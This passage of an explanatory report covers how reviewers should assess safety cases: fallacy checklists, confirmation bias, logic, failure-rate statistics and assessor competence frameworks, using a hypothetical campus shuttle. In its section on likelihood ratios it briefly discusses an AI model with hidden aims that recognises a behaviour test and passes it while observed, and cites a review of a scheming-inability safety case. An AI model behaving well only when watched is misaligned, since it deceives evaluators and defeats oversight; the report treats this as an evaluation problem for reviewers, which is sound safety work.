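| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 22 pages of text | 3, one later withdrawn | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Managing all European airspace as one system | 2 pages of diagrams | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |

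The most common problem in the first case was evidence that did not support the claim directly above it. For example, the case gave four premises for the claim that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Three of them stated only that somebody had specified various aspects of the training, which does not help a reviewer judge whether the training was good.

In the third case, the writers argued that the whole airspace would be safe because each region would be. They did not consider what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft to a controller in the next. Both reviewers caught this mistake. Greenwell and colleagues call it fallacious composition, which means inferring a property of the whole system from its parts without considering how the parts interact. The shuttle's developer made the same mistake with the detector and the brake.

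The researchers then built a checklist. They took five general catalogues of fallacies, each with 32 to 107 entries, and removed the kinds they did not expect in a safety case, such as appeals to emotion and deliberate deceit. Merging near-duplicates left 33 fallacies. They sorted these into eight groups, mostly by type of argument, so that a reviewer who meets statistics, for example, knows which mistakes to check for. An existing scheme sorted fallacies by how they damage an argument, but a reviewer would have to know what was wrong before looking it up. The examples below apply the groups to the shuttle.

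| Group | What goes wrong | A possible example for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | The argument assumes its own conclusion | The shuttle is safe because it runs only when conditions are safe for it |
| Diversionary arguments | Irrelevant material hides weak support | Forty pages on the battery surround one paragraph on the brake |
| Fallacious appeals | An irrelevant authority or comparison replaces evidence | Three other campuses have bought the shuttle |
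| Mathematical fallacies | The statistics do not support the conclusion | Summer images stand for the whole year |
| Unsupported assertions | A claim has no evidence | "No other hazards exist", with no account of a search |
| Anecdotal arguments | The writer generalises from favourable circumstances | The shuttle stopped for every visitor on the open day |
| Omission of key evidence | The argument lacks something it needs | Nobody examines what the detector and the brake share |
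| Linguistic fallacies | The wording misleads | "Detects" means "at 8 metres" on one page and "eventually" on another |

An argument can resemble a fallacy on the list and still be sound. Claiming that no other hazards exist because nobody has found any is a fallacy, but Greenwell and colleagues accept the claim if the writer can point to a thorough enough search. Reviewer A objected to an argument of this kind in the Swiss case, and the two reviewers later agreed that the reasoning was acceptable.

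For anyone choosing reviewers, the disagreement between the two readers matters more than the number of fallacies. They agreed on only eight of the 45 fallacies in the three cases. Part of the disagreement arose because one weak inference recurred throughout the first case and reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few times. But even without that whole category of fallacy, they agreed on only four of 29. In the first case, each found two passages of ambiguous or misleading language, with none in common. Reviewer A found a wider variety of fallacies there, which the researchers thought might reflect greater experience with logic.

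The study had only two readers and three cases, two of them preliminary, so its figures cannot establish a general rate of error. The readers judged only the form of the arguments, so a fallacy did not mean that the airspace or the waste store was dangerous. The study still gives a reason to have more than one person read a case. The researchers planned controlled trials with students and engineers to test whether the checklist makes reviewers more accurate.

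### Confirmation bias

A reviewer starts from what the developer has chosen to present. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, considers this the main weakness of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. In her lecture slides, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she argues that people who set out to prove a system is safe will concentrate on the evidence that it is, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. They can always build some argument for safety, she says, even when the system is dangerous. She proposes that certification should no longer be based on such arguments.

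The shuttle's developer could have made this mistake without being dishonest. Someone looking for support for "one in a million" finds two good test results that multiply to that figure, and has no reason to check the wiring diagram. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that Leveson's criticisms echo the findings of the Nimrod inquiry. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, considers it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

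Defenders of safety cases mostly accept that confirmation bias exists. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins say some objections to safety cases rest on false premises, such as the idea that developers write them only at the end of a project, but they regard confirmation bias as a credible risk. Peter Wilkinson, a former British offshore regulator who helped to set up Australia's offshore safety authority, agrees in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that the bias matters. He says it is why British and Australian offshore regulators put so much emphasis on challenging each case rigorously.

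Others doubt that the alternative is better. Leveson defended her position in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers. Les Chambers, who had written a safety case for part of an underground railway, objected that under any system of regulation a developer supplies evidence to a regulator and can be selective about it. Leveson replied that a developer who must follow a prescribed process cannot choose what to show or leave out bad results. Chambers had already pointed out that a record of a test or review often reveals little about whether it was effective. A prescribed process would have exposed the shuttle's camera only if it had included a search for shared parts and someone had done that search properly.

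*Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a message to the same list, reports that companies present the same case for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to regulators who require safety cases. Its writer saw no systematic bias in how assessors approached the safety case submissions, but this is one person's impression of assessors he or she admired. Nobody in the exchange had measured the bias under either system.

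Leveson and Wilkinson agree more than they seem to, since both think the value of a safety case depends on who challenges it. Wilkinson thinks regulators in Britain and Australia have had the quality, status and pay to challenge safety cases well. Leveson doubted that the United States could find enough regulators able to evaluate any argument put to them, or the money to fund the work. If she is right about the shortage, the bias will go uncorrected even though capable reviewers could correct it.

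Reviewers can also change the task so that the bias works in their favour. Matthew Squair, another engineer in the 2014 thread, said that he would trust safety cases more if people with no stake in the system reviewed them pitilessly, and more still if the case became an argument that the system is unsafe. Someone trying to prove that the shuttle is dangerous has good reason to look for a shared camera. But a reviewer can probably always argue that a system is unsafe, too, and so still has to weigh the opposing case against the original.

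Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) say the developer should search vigorously for defeaters while writing the case and record how each was resolved. This record saves reviewers from raising doubts the developer has already resolved. Reviewers still can't assume the record is complete, because a developer may include only the doubts that were easy to answer.

### How much logic does a reviewer need?

Rushby, a computer scientist, wants reviewers to judge safety arguments against the standard of logic. In a deductive argument, anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion, whatever the subject. Reviewers can therefore check the reasoning in a safety case for brakes without knowing anything about brakes, then ask a brake engineer whether the premises are true. Rushby regrets the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's influence on safety cases. In the 1950s, Toulmin developed a way of analysing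 arguments in fields such as ethics, where people may not agree on the premises. Rushby thinks Toulmin gave up the separation between reasoning and subject matter that makes logic useful.

Rushby concedes that a safety case cannot be a proof, because most of its steps make their conclusions likely without guaranteeing them, and that there is no generally agreed method for assessing such steps. He and Bloomfield therefore check a case's logic first and calculate probabilities only if it passes. The shuttle developer calculated a very precise figure from a step that did not hold, which shows why the logic check comes first.

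Some researchers would automate part of the check. Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues (2019) propose expressing assurance cases in a logic that software can check for consistency, since fallacies can undermine arguments written in ordinary language. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016), in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, also cite the cost of the expertise that manual review requires. The poor agreement between Greenwell's two readers suggests that human reviewers could use help.

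Patrick Graydon was unconvinced that making safety or security arguments formal brings a benefit. For *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015), he searched four digital libraries for proposals to do this and narrowed 72 candidates to 20 papers. Few contained an explicit claim that formality brings a benefit, and none supported such a claim with substantial evidence. Graydon selected and read the papers alone, so he may have missed some, but a well-supported benefit would have been hard to overlook in all 20.

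He also argues that formalising an argument can move a doubt without removing it. In a typical safety case, the premises are that the engineers searched adequately for hazards and dealt with every hazard they found, and the conclusion is that they dealt with every hazard. This argument is not deductive, because an adequate search can still miss a hazard. A writer can make it deductive by changing the first premise to "the engineers found every hazard". The argument is then valid, but the reviewer has as much reason to doubt the new premise as they had to doubt the original inference.

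His other objection is that managers, operators and maintenance engineers use a safety case after the reviewer has finished with it, and few of them read formal logic. Supporters of formal methods have noticed the problem. Nemouchi and colleagues grant that assurance cases are mainly for people to read. One group in Graydon's survey generated safety arguments automatically from computer proofs and found that the results usually contained too much detail.

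Most of the 33 fallacies concern irrelevant evidence, missing evidence or vague words, which a proof checker would not detect. This seems to support Graydon, but Greenwell and colleagues left errors of formal logic out of their list because they expected them to be rare in safety cases, so the list is not evidence that such errors are rare. The three cases are slightly better evidence, because the two readers' tallies include no errors of formal logic.

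Barrett and colleagues have tried both a plain check of the logic and a more mathematical method. Two members of the team each took one branch of DeepMind's argument, checked whether every element followed logically, and then criticised each other's work. This produced a list of defeaters that the team could attach to the argument. Two members also used confirmation theory, a formal way of assessing how strongly evidence favours a claim over its denial. They valued having to look at the evidence from several angles, but the team did not find the outputs directly useful. This is only one team's experience, but it fits the view that logic helps reviewers most by disciplining their own thinking.

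Much of the dispute disappears when checking an argument's logic is separated from writing it in symbols. Graydon objects mainly to the symbols and to the idea that deduction removes doubt, but a reviewer can apply Rushby's test in plain English. In the shuttle's case, the test would show that the multiplication needs independence as a premise. If the developer then added the sentence "the two failures are independent", proof-checking software would accept the argument, and only someone who knew about the camera, or thought to ask, would reject it.

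A reviewer therefore needs enough logic to ask what else must be true for a conclusion to follow, but seldom needs to read formal notation. The safety case should also include the answer, in words that other people can understand. In three years, a technician may want to replace the shuttle's camera with a cheaper one, and will need to know that the emergency brake depends on it.

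## Which statistical judgements must a reviewer be able to make?

The shuttle's developer claims that it causes fewer than one serious injury per 100,000 hours, and offers as evidence 20,000 hours of operation without an injury. This is weak evidence, because a shuttle that caused serious injuries at exactly the claimed limit would have an 82% chance of causing none in 20,000 hours, and one five times as dangerous would still have a 37% chance.

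Reviewers meet a handful of problems like this one again and again, and they can handle most of them with a calculator.

### What a clean record shows

If injuries happen at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To find the highest rate that is still plausible after T hours without an injury, a reviewer sets this chance to 5% and solves for λ. This gives (ln 20)/T, or about 3/T, which is the 95% upper bound on the rate.

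For the shuttle, 3/20,000 is 1.5 injuries per 10,000 hours, which is fifteen times the claimed limit. To support the claim, the developer needs about 300,000 hours without an injury. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same figure, and 460,000 hours for 99% confidence. Twenty shuttles running ten hours a day would take about four years to reach 300,000 hours.

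One injury would raise the requirement to about 474,000 hours. The chance of at most one injury is e^(−m)(1 + m), where m is the rate multiplied by the hours, and this chance falls to 5% when m reaches 4.74. Two injuries would raise the requirement to about 630,000 hours. The developer may not start counting hours again after an accident and present the new record as injury-free.

"95% confidence" is easy to misinterpret. It means that if the shuttle's true rate were above the bound, a record this good would occur less than 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound, which depends on what the reviewer had reason to believe beforehand. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the two meanings are radically different. Even the experts Ladkin and Littlewood explain 95% confidence as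 a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true.

A reviewer who knows the rule can also catch mistakes in reference tables. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reprints a table from IEC 61508 in which the lowest safety level requires 3 million failure-free hours for 95% confidence but only 460,000 for 99%. Higher confidence requires more hours, so the 99% figure should be 4.6 million.

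### Which hours count

The 3/T rule works only if the failure rate is constant, the system stays the same and future use matches the recorded use. Ladkin and Littlewood add that the developer must have detected every failure. They also require future inputs to follow exactly the same distribution as the recorded ones, because one rare new input may make the software fail.

A reviewer of the shuttle's record would start by asking where the 20,000 hours came from. If the campus was empty for 12,000 of them, only 8,000 hours provide evidence about pedestrians, and the bound rises from 15 to 37.5 injuries per 100,000 hours. If the company retrained the detector after 15,000 hours, the current version has run for only 5,000, and the bound is sixty times the claimed limit. Daniels and Tudor would restart the count after any software change unless the developer can justify keeping the earlier hours.

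Their larger objection is to applying the rule to software at all. Software does not wear out, and a program that fails on a particular input will fail every time it receives that input in the same state. Those who defend the statistics reply that nobody knows when such an input will arrive, so failures are still unpredictable in practice. Daniels and Tudor answer with the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If someone had started it on 1 March 2016, it would have run without failure for 35,040 hours, much longer than the shuttle's clean record, and then failed on 29 February 2020.

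Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call it a textbook mistake to test a date-dependent program without sampling the dates on which it will run. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, also argues that Daniels and Tudor's examples violate the conditions of the model they are meant to discredit. Both replies are right about the mathematics, but someone must still recognise that 29 February needs testing. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer had deliberately avoided any dependence on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer anyway, a test they could not have arrived at by calculation, and the software soon stopped working properly.

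### The margin on a test score

The detector missed 50 pedestrians in 50,000 images, a miss rate of 0.1%. Another 50,000 images from the same source would give a slightly different miss rate, and the standard error measures how much these rates vary. For a proportion p from N independent images, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/N), or 0.014 percentage points here. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 0.03 points, so the miss rate on images like these is probably between 0.07% and 0.13%.

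The calculation treats every image as an independent observation. Suppose instead that the images come from 500 video clips, each with 100 nearly identical frames of one person. The developer then has closer to 500 observations than 50,000, and the margin is about ten times wider, at 0.28 points. That is larger than the score itself, so the lower end of the range falls below zero, a sign that the formula no longer works.

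Similar frames widen the margin of error even if they are not identical. *GYROval* (2026), which concerns tests of AI models' cultural values, cites a correction from survey research called the design effect. It equals 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of observations in each group and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The margin is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. With 100 frames in a clip and ρ at 0.1, the design effect is 10.9 and the margin is 3.3 times as wide.

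A reviewer can often avoid the formula by counting people instead of frames. If all 50 misses came from one clip, in which the detector missed a pedestrian in half the frames, then it failed on one pedestrian in 500. By the arithmetic used for a single injury, the failure rate per pedestrian could be as high as 4.74/500, or nearly 1%. The rate per pedestrian is also more useful than the rate per frame, because the safety case depends on encounters with pedestrians.

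Small samples need a different formula for the margin of error. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the usual formula when samples are large. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested that formula on 80,000 simulated sets of large language model test results, each with 3 to 100 questions and a known true score. On the 100-question tests, ranges that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. When a model answers every question correctly, even on a 20-question test, the usual formula gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies that the model would never make a mistake.

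The shuttle's emergency brake has the same problem, because its failure rate is estimated from one failure in 1,000 trials. The usual formula gives a range from below zero to 0.3%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which standard software can calculate, or a simple Bayesian one. Either gives a range of about 0.02% to 0.56%, so the brake's true failure rate might be five in 1,000.

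Many tests of frontier AI are small because experts must write the questions. Bowyer and colleagues mention a mathematics benchmark with around 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. Larger tests also mislead readers who ignore the margin of error. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for calculating this margin, warns that a two-point gap between models is often noise, even with a few thousand questions. It also cites a finding that standard errors can more than triple once the analyst accounts for repeated answers to the same question.

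According to *GYROval*, corrections for grouped data tend to understate the uncertainty when there are fewer than about 50 groups. With 11 to 20 groups, a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one 8% to 12% of the time. If the company filmed all 500 of the shuttle's clips on eight days, and the detector's performance depends on the light, the developer may have only eight groups.

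### Starting from what is already known

The 3/T rule uses only the hours. Before the shuttle carries its first passenger, a reviewer who has seen a careful design and thorough tests already has some reason to expect a low injury rate. Bayesian statistics can combine that expectation with the operating record.

Suppose a reviewer thinks the shuttle causes either one injury per million hours, which is the engineers' goal, or slightly more than one per 100,000, which breaks the claim. The reviewer is 90% confident in the lower rate, so the odds in its favour are 9 to 1. The chance of 20,000 hours without an injury is 98% at the lower rate and 82% at the higher one. Such a record is therefore 1.2 times as likely at the lower rate, and the odds rise to 9 × 1.2, or about 10.8 to 1. This raises the reviewer's confidence from 90% to 91.5%.

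| Confidence in the lower rate before the trial | Confidence after 20,000 clean hours | Clean hours needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91.5% | 83,000 |
| 50% | 54.5% | 327,000 |
| 10% | 11.7% | 571,000 |

Considering only two possible failure rates is a simplification, since the true rate could be anything. A full Bayesian analysis uses a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible rate. Few reviewers could justify a prior in that much detail, and when a system has hardly ever failed, the conclusion depends heavily on those details.

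Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem. The reviewer states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is no more than one per million hours." The method then finds, among all the prior distributions that fit this statement, the one that gives the claim the least support. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for a clean record, this prior puts all its probability on two rates, the engineers' goal and the claimed limit, where a bad shuttle is hardest to tell from a good one. The simple calculation above is therefore the conservative one, and the table shows the least confidence each reviewer could justify.

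Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars. To show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers in the United States, a developer who ignores prior evidence needs 275 million miles without a death. If the reviewer is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles are enough. With only 10% confidence, the requirement is 476 million. A conservative method can therefore require less testing than ignoring prior evidence, but the source of the 90% confidence is then very important.

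Zhao and colleagues suggest taking this confidence from the history of similar systems that passed similar checks, or from the verification of a simple backup that does not use machine learning. The shuttle's developer might cite the emergency brake, but a reviewer who accepted it as an independent backup would carry the mistake about the shared camera into the prior. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, mention formal methods for turning expert judgement into probabilities. These methods make the judgement easier to inspect. If several starting figures are defensible, Salako and Muhammad advise trying each to see whether the conclusion changes.

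The same approach can show how much an old version's record counts towards the safety case for an update. In the car example, suppose the old version has completed its 69 million miles. If the reviewer is certain that the new version is at least as safe, it needs no further testing. If the reviewer is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death, and if 80% sure, about 170 million. A developer who writes "the update only improves performance" is asking the reviewer to be certain and to require no further testing.

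A single failure lowers a reviewer's confidence far more than a month without one raises it. An injury is ten times as likely if the true rate is one per 100,000 hours as if it is one per million, so one injury would reduce the shuttle reviewer's odds from 10.8 to 1 to about even. A conservative analysis, which allows for still higher rates, would reduce them further.

Salako and Muhammad show that the amount of detail in the failure log also affects how confident a reviewer can be. They consider software that decides whether a self-driving car should intervene, which can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. After one failure, a conservative reviewer who knows only that something went wrong can return to 95% confidence after enough operation without failures. But if the reviewer knows which kind of failure it was, and had allowed that a good system might never fail in that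 way, then in the worst case no amount of operation without failures restores that confidence. Because a less detailed log can leave the reviewer more confident, a reviewer should ask for the detailed one, together with evidence of how often even good systems make each kind of mistake.

Conservative methods are also easy to misuse. The worst prior for one question, such as whether the rate is below a limit, may not be the worst for another, such as how many injuries to expect. Zhao and colleagues show that using one in place of the other produces optimistic errors. Researchers have therefore derived separate results for different questions. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, find the worst-case chance that software will keep running without failure, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly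 Correlated Tests* (2022) deals with tests that may not be independent.

### Rates too low to test

The shuttle's target is less demanding than those in aviation, which usually require less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the 3/T rule, a developer would need 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure to support that figure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked whether a Bayesian could do better. An observer with almost no prior belief who sees a system run for some period without failure should expect only a 50:50 chance of another period as long. The shuttle's 20,000 hours without failure would give it an even chance of 20,000 more, and one chance in six of 100,000 more. Littlewood and Strigini admit that such ignorance is unrealistic, so they also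 tried real prior beliefs. In one example, a system needs an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and testers have seen it run for 1,000. An observer can reach that conclusion only with a prior belief of about 46%, so the test adds almost nothing.

Working at NASA, Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They calculated that if a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers would wait, on average, more than a million years to see one failure with a single copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

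Littlewood and Strigini also examined a popular shortcut: fix each bug as it appears, plot the falling failure rate and extend the line. For one experimental program, the line reached the required level after 23 bugs, but finding the last of them would have taken about 340,000 years. They explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and nobody can put a limit on how much worse it might make the system.

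These results rule out testing as the only support for very low failure rates, but testing can still support less demanding targets. The computerised protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands because the plant had other protection, including a hard-wired backup. According to Littlewood and Strigini's 2022 letter, statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that the system met this target. Showing this at 99% confidence takes about 4,600 demands without a failure.

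Aviation's main software standard, DO-178C, instead assigns no failure rates to software and relies on a disciplined development process. Daniels and Tudor point to nearly 30 years of good service under the standard and its predecessor. Littlewood and Strigini agree that the flying record is extraordinarily impressive, but reply that citing it is itself a statistical argument, and a vague one. Making that argument properly would require showing that most of the systems had met their targets and that following the standard was the reason. Even then, the result would be a probability that the next aircraft will meet its target.

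A reviewer assessing a claim of one failure per billion hours should ask what supports it besides the test hours. If the only other support is a good development process, the developer may still have reason for confidence but has not measured the failure rate. Sometimes it is better to change the design so that no single component needs such a low rate, as at Sizewell B.

### Evidence that would look the same either way

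Much of the evidence in a safety case does not come as a rate, but a reviewer can still estimate how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and how likely if it were false. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which is the number that multiplied the shuttle reviewer's odds earlier. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence should not change anyone's confidence in the claim.

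The emergency brake trials provide no evidence about whether the brake and the detector can fail together. They were run with a clean lens, so the results would have been the same whether or not mud could disable both systems, which means the likelihood ratio is 1.

The likelihood ratio depends on the injury rate we assume if the claim is false. The chance of 20,000 hours without an injury is 98% at the claimed rate of one injury per million hours, 82% at one per 100,000 and 14% at one per 10,000. The ratio is therefore only 1.2 when the claimed rate is compared with one per 100,000, but about 7 when it is compared with one per 10,000. The clean record is some evidence that the rate is not as high as one per 10,000 hours, but almost none that the shuttle meets its claim. A developer can mistake the first conclusion for the second.

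The problem is worse in tests of AI models, because a model may recognise a test. Suppose a model with harmless aims would pass a behaviour test 99% of the time, and a model with hidden aims, knowing it was being observed, would pass 90% of the time. A pass is then only 1.1 times as likely from the harmless model as from the other. How often a model with hidden aims would fail matters much more than the high pass rate. METR in effect raised this objection to the artificial scenarios in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6.

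Ratios from independent pieces of evidence multiply. Ten tests with a ratio of 2 each would together give 1,024, but if all ten measure the same thing in slightly different ways, the true figure may be little more than 2. Barrett and colleagues applied confirmation theory in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, but decided against publishing numerical ratios because the figures would have been highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right ability. They used five verbal grades instead, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. This seems sensible, since a precise ratio would have suggested knowledge that nobody had. It is still worth asking how much more likely a result is if the claim is true than if it is false, even when the answer is only "about the same either way".

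### How much statistics a reviewer needs

IEC 61508 restricts its statistical methods for software to people "competent in statistical analysis". Ladkin and Littlewood complain that the annex setting out those methods contains much less than a basic course, so it gives little help to anyone who lacks that competence. The reviewer is often the only person who can stop developers who simply want to "put in the numbers" from their operating records and read off a safety level. Assessors had told Ladkin that a sizeable number of developers want to do this.

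These judgements take less mathematics than the standard's wording suggests. Every reviewer who accepts or rejects a numerical claim should be able to work out 3/T, estimate a rough margin of error for a test score, and say what counts as one observation, such as an hour, a frame or a pedestrian. They should also be able to explain in plain words what would invalidate the calculation. A reviewer with these skills would find the fifteenfold gap in the shuttle's record within minutes. Researchers have tested by experiment whether a short course can teach them.

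A reviewer should call a statistician when the answer depends on choices that a calculator cannot check. This happens when a case relies on a prior belief to reduce the test hours, when it uses a record from an earlier version or another site, or when the system has failed and the developer still claims high confidence. It also happens when the data fall into only a few groups, such as eight days of filming. It is better to call the statistician early, while the company can still film on forty more days, because later analysis can't make up for the missing data.

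The reviewer still has to explain the system to the statistician. A statistician would ask whether the 20,000 hours represent normal use, but might not know that the campus empties in July.

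## How do competence frameworks describe a safety assessor?

IEC 61508 requires everyone who works on a safety-related system to have training, technical knowledge, experience and qualifications that suit their specific duties. Their organisation must assess their competence and keep a record. The first edition only recommended this. HSE noted in 2007 that a draft of the second edition had made it mandatory. The second edition came out in 2010 and is still in force.

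The requirement is for people to be competent at their own task, so not everyone has to become a safety expert. *Competence Guidelines*, published by the 61508 Association, an industry group that supports users of the standard, gives the example of someone who installs a pressure transmitter and needs to be competent to install it.

The standard specifies neither how to define competence nor how to assess it, as Generowicz (2013) points out in *Competency Based Assessment in Functional Safety*, so employers must decide both. The *Functional safety handbook* from ABB, a maker of industrial control systems, adds that the standard does not directly link the rigour it requires to competence. A company could therefore claim to comply whether it watched its assessors at work or just read their CVs.

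The third edition may narrow this gap. Voting on it closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC (2026) lists "more detailed requirements on competence of people" among the changes. The list in the February 2025 draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), did not include this item. The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

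### The British frameworks

Britain produced detailed competence criteria early, in 1999, and companies elsewhere have built schemes on them. HSE commissioned the criteria, and the British Computer Society developed them with the Institution of Electrical Engineers, a predecessor of the IET. According to SCSC's newsletter, Safety Systems (2007), a rewritten version followed that year to fit HSE's new guidance on managing competence.

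HSE's 2007 guidance gives employers 15 principles for running a competence system but no criteria for judging competence. It tells employers to choose criteria that allow a clear-cut assessment, to give every assessment an expiry date, and to check the competence of the people who assess others. It also suggests that they look for ways to make safety depend less on competence.

The criteria describe the abilities needed for twelve kinds of work, including hazard analysis, software, procurement and independent safety assessment. For each kind, they list tasks and personal attributes.

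The ISA Working Group drew on both documents for its competency framework for assessors, which it issued in 2009 and reissued with minor amendments in 2013. The IET's *Independent Safety Assurance (ISA) and the Independent Safety Assurance (ISA) Working Group* still directs assessors to the framework. The criteria were revised again in 2016, as an IET code of practice.

### What the ISA framework asks for

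*Independent Safety Assessment of Safety Arguments* (Froome, 2005), a paper based on work for the Ministry of Defence, divided an assessor's competence into technical, auditing and behavioural categories. The ISA Working Group kept most of the content but moved auditing into technical skills and made knowledge a separate category. It then matched the categories to 15 assessor competencies from the IET criteria, numbered ISA1 to ISA15.

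| Type | Area | Competencies |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Safety principles | Knowing how engineers achieve functional safety (ISA13) and the principles of assuring it (ISA14) |
| Technical | Assessment and auditing | Understanding the system's scope and context (ISA1); choosing a strategy (ISA2); planning the work (ISA3); auditing (ISA4); reviewing safety documents (ISA5); checking safety analyses (ISA6) |
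| Technical | General skills | Writing reports (ISA8) |
| Behavioural | Conduct and character | Reaching a judgement (ISA7); following findings through (ISA9); working methodically (ISA10); drawing information out of people (ISA11); communicating well (ISA12); having integrity and the standing to be believed (ISA15) |
| Knowledge | Domain and technology, law and standards, other engineering disciplines | None of the 15; the group refers readers to other parts of the criteria or to lists of standards |

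The technical type also includes safety techniques such as hazard analysis, for which the group again refers readers to other parts of the criteria.

The framework classes forming a judgement as a behavioural competency, along with resisting inappropriate influence and recognising when independence is under threat. This makes sense, since an assessor may see a flaw and still give in to a project that is running late. But according to the framework, buyers do not usually specify behavioural competencies when they hire an independent safety assessor (ISA), so they may leave out six of the fifteen competencies, including forming a judgement.

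The criteria define three levels. A supervised practitioner knows enough to work on a task without overburdening whoever checks the results, and may come from projects unrelated to safety. A practitioner can work without detailed supervision. An expert can take overall responsibility for a task, even under pressure.

An assessor can support a claim of competence with projects on a CV, training records, qualifications, peer-reviewed papers, contributions to standards and work on safety committees. The framework describes training as a useful indicator that is "not sufficient on its own". Buyers may interview the assessor to check the claims, and should hire an adviser if they cannot judge the answers themselves.

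This evidence shows what assessors have worked on, but not whether they find flaws. An assessor could have an impressive CV after approving ten safety cases that each contained a mistake like the shuttle's shared camera.

### Argument and statistics

The framework barely covers skill in argument. It lists "Assessment of Safety Cases" as one example of an assessment skill, but doesn't explain what the assessment involves. It doesn't mention unstated premises, defeaters or fallacies.

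Froome had been more specific four years earlier. He wrote that the assessor examines each part of the safety argument to decide whether it is complete and correct, and has to work out the argument if the developer never wrote it down. He also suggested that projects monitor assessors by checking how much of the argument they have covered. Coverage is easier to check than good judgement, though it does not prove that the assessor noticed anything.

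The ISA Working Group later filled some of this gap with its *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016), which requires the assessor to show competence in the kinds of argument and evidence that a safety case for such a system typically contains. The plan must also explain how the team will fill any gaps in its competence, including foreseeable ones such as those left by a retirement.

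Neither document mentions statistics. The nearest entries in the framework are risk assessment and the setting of safety integrity levels, which are bands of required reliability. An assessor could correctly conclude that a brake should fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, but not know whether one failure in 1,000 trials shows that the brake meets that target. Yet Froome describes assessors estimating software and hardware reliability themselves, so statistical work was already part of the job. Generowicz lists interpreting failure data, including its relevance and confidence levels, among the skills that are impractical to assess by examination.

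The group presents its entries as examples and tells organisations to add categories where necessary, so the omission does not mean that assessors lack the skill. But a buyer who copied only the examples would not ask about the skill.

### A specification for the shuttle's reviewer

Under the framework, the buyer first describes the system, how the developer built it and where it will run. For the shuttle, the description would include a learned pedestrian detector, an emergency brake that uses the same camera as the detector, and a campus with icy roads in winter.

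The buyer then decides how rigorous the review should be, which affects how capable the reviewer must be. According to the working group's 2016 guidance, rigour should depend on how likely the safety case is to contain serious errors and how much harm the system could do, not on the risk the developer claims. A buyer who believed that the detector and the brake fail together only once in a million might hire a weaker reviewer, who would be less likely to discover that the figure was wrong.

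A specification for the shuttle might look like this:

| What the reviewer must be able to do | Evidence to ask for | Coverage in the ISA framework |
|---|---|---|
| Plan the review and trace each claim to test records | A past assessment report, with confidential details removed | Detailed |
| Explain how road vehicles fail, including on ice | An account of a relevant accident and what it implies for the shuttle | General: knowledge of the domain |
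| Judge whether the detector's test images represent the campus | A critique of a data set for a similar detector | General: knowledge of the technology |
| Find the unstated premise that the detector and brake fail independently | A written review of a sample case with a planted flaw | One example, "Assessment of Safety Cases" |
| Work out what 20,000 hours without an injury show | A short calculation, with its assumptions explained | None |
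| Refuse to endorse the case under pressure, and admit ignorance | An interview, and a reference from a project whose case the reviewer rejected | Detailed, but buyers usually leave it out |

The right-hand column shows how much the buyer must add. The framework's example technologies include formal methods and embedded real-time systems but not machine learning. A planned British framework for AI assurance may cover machine learning.

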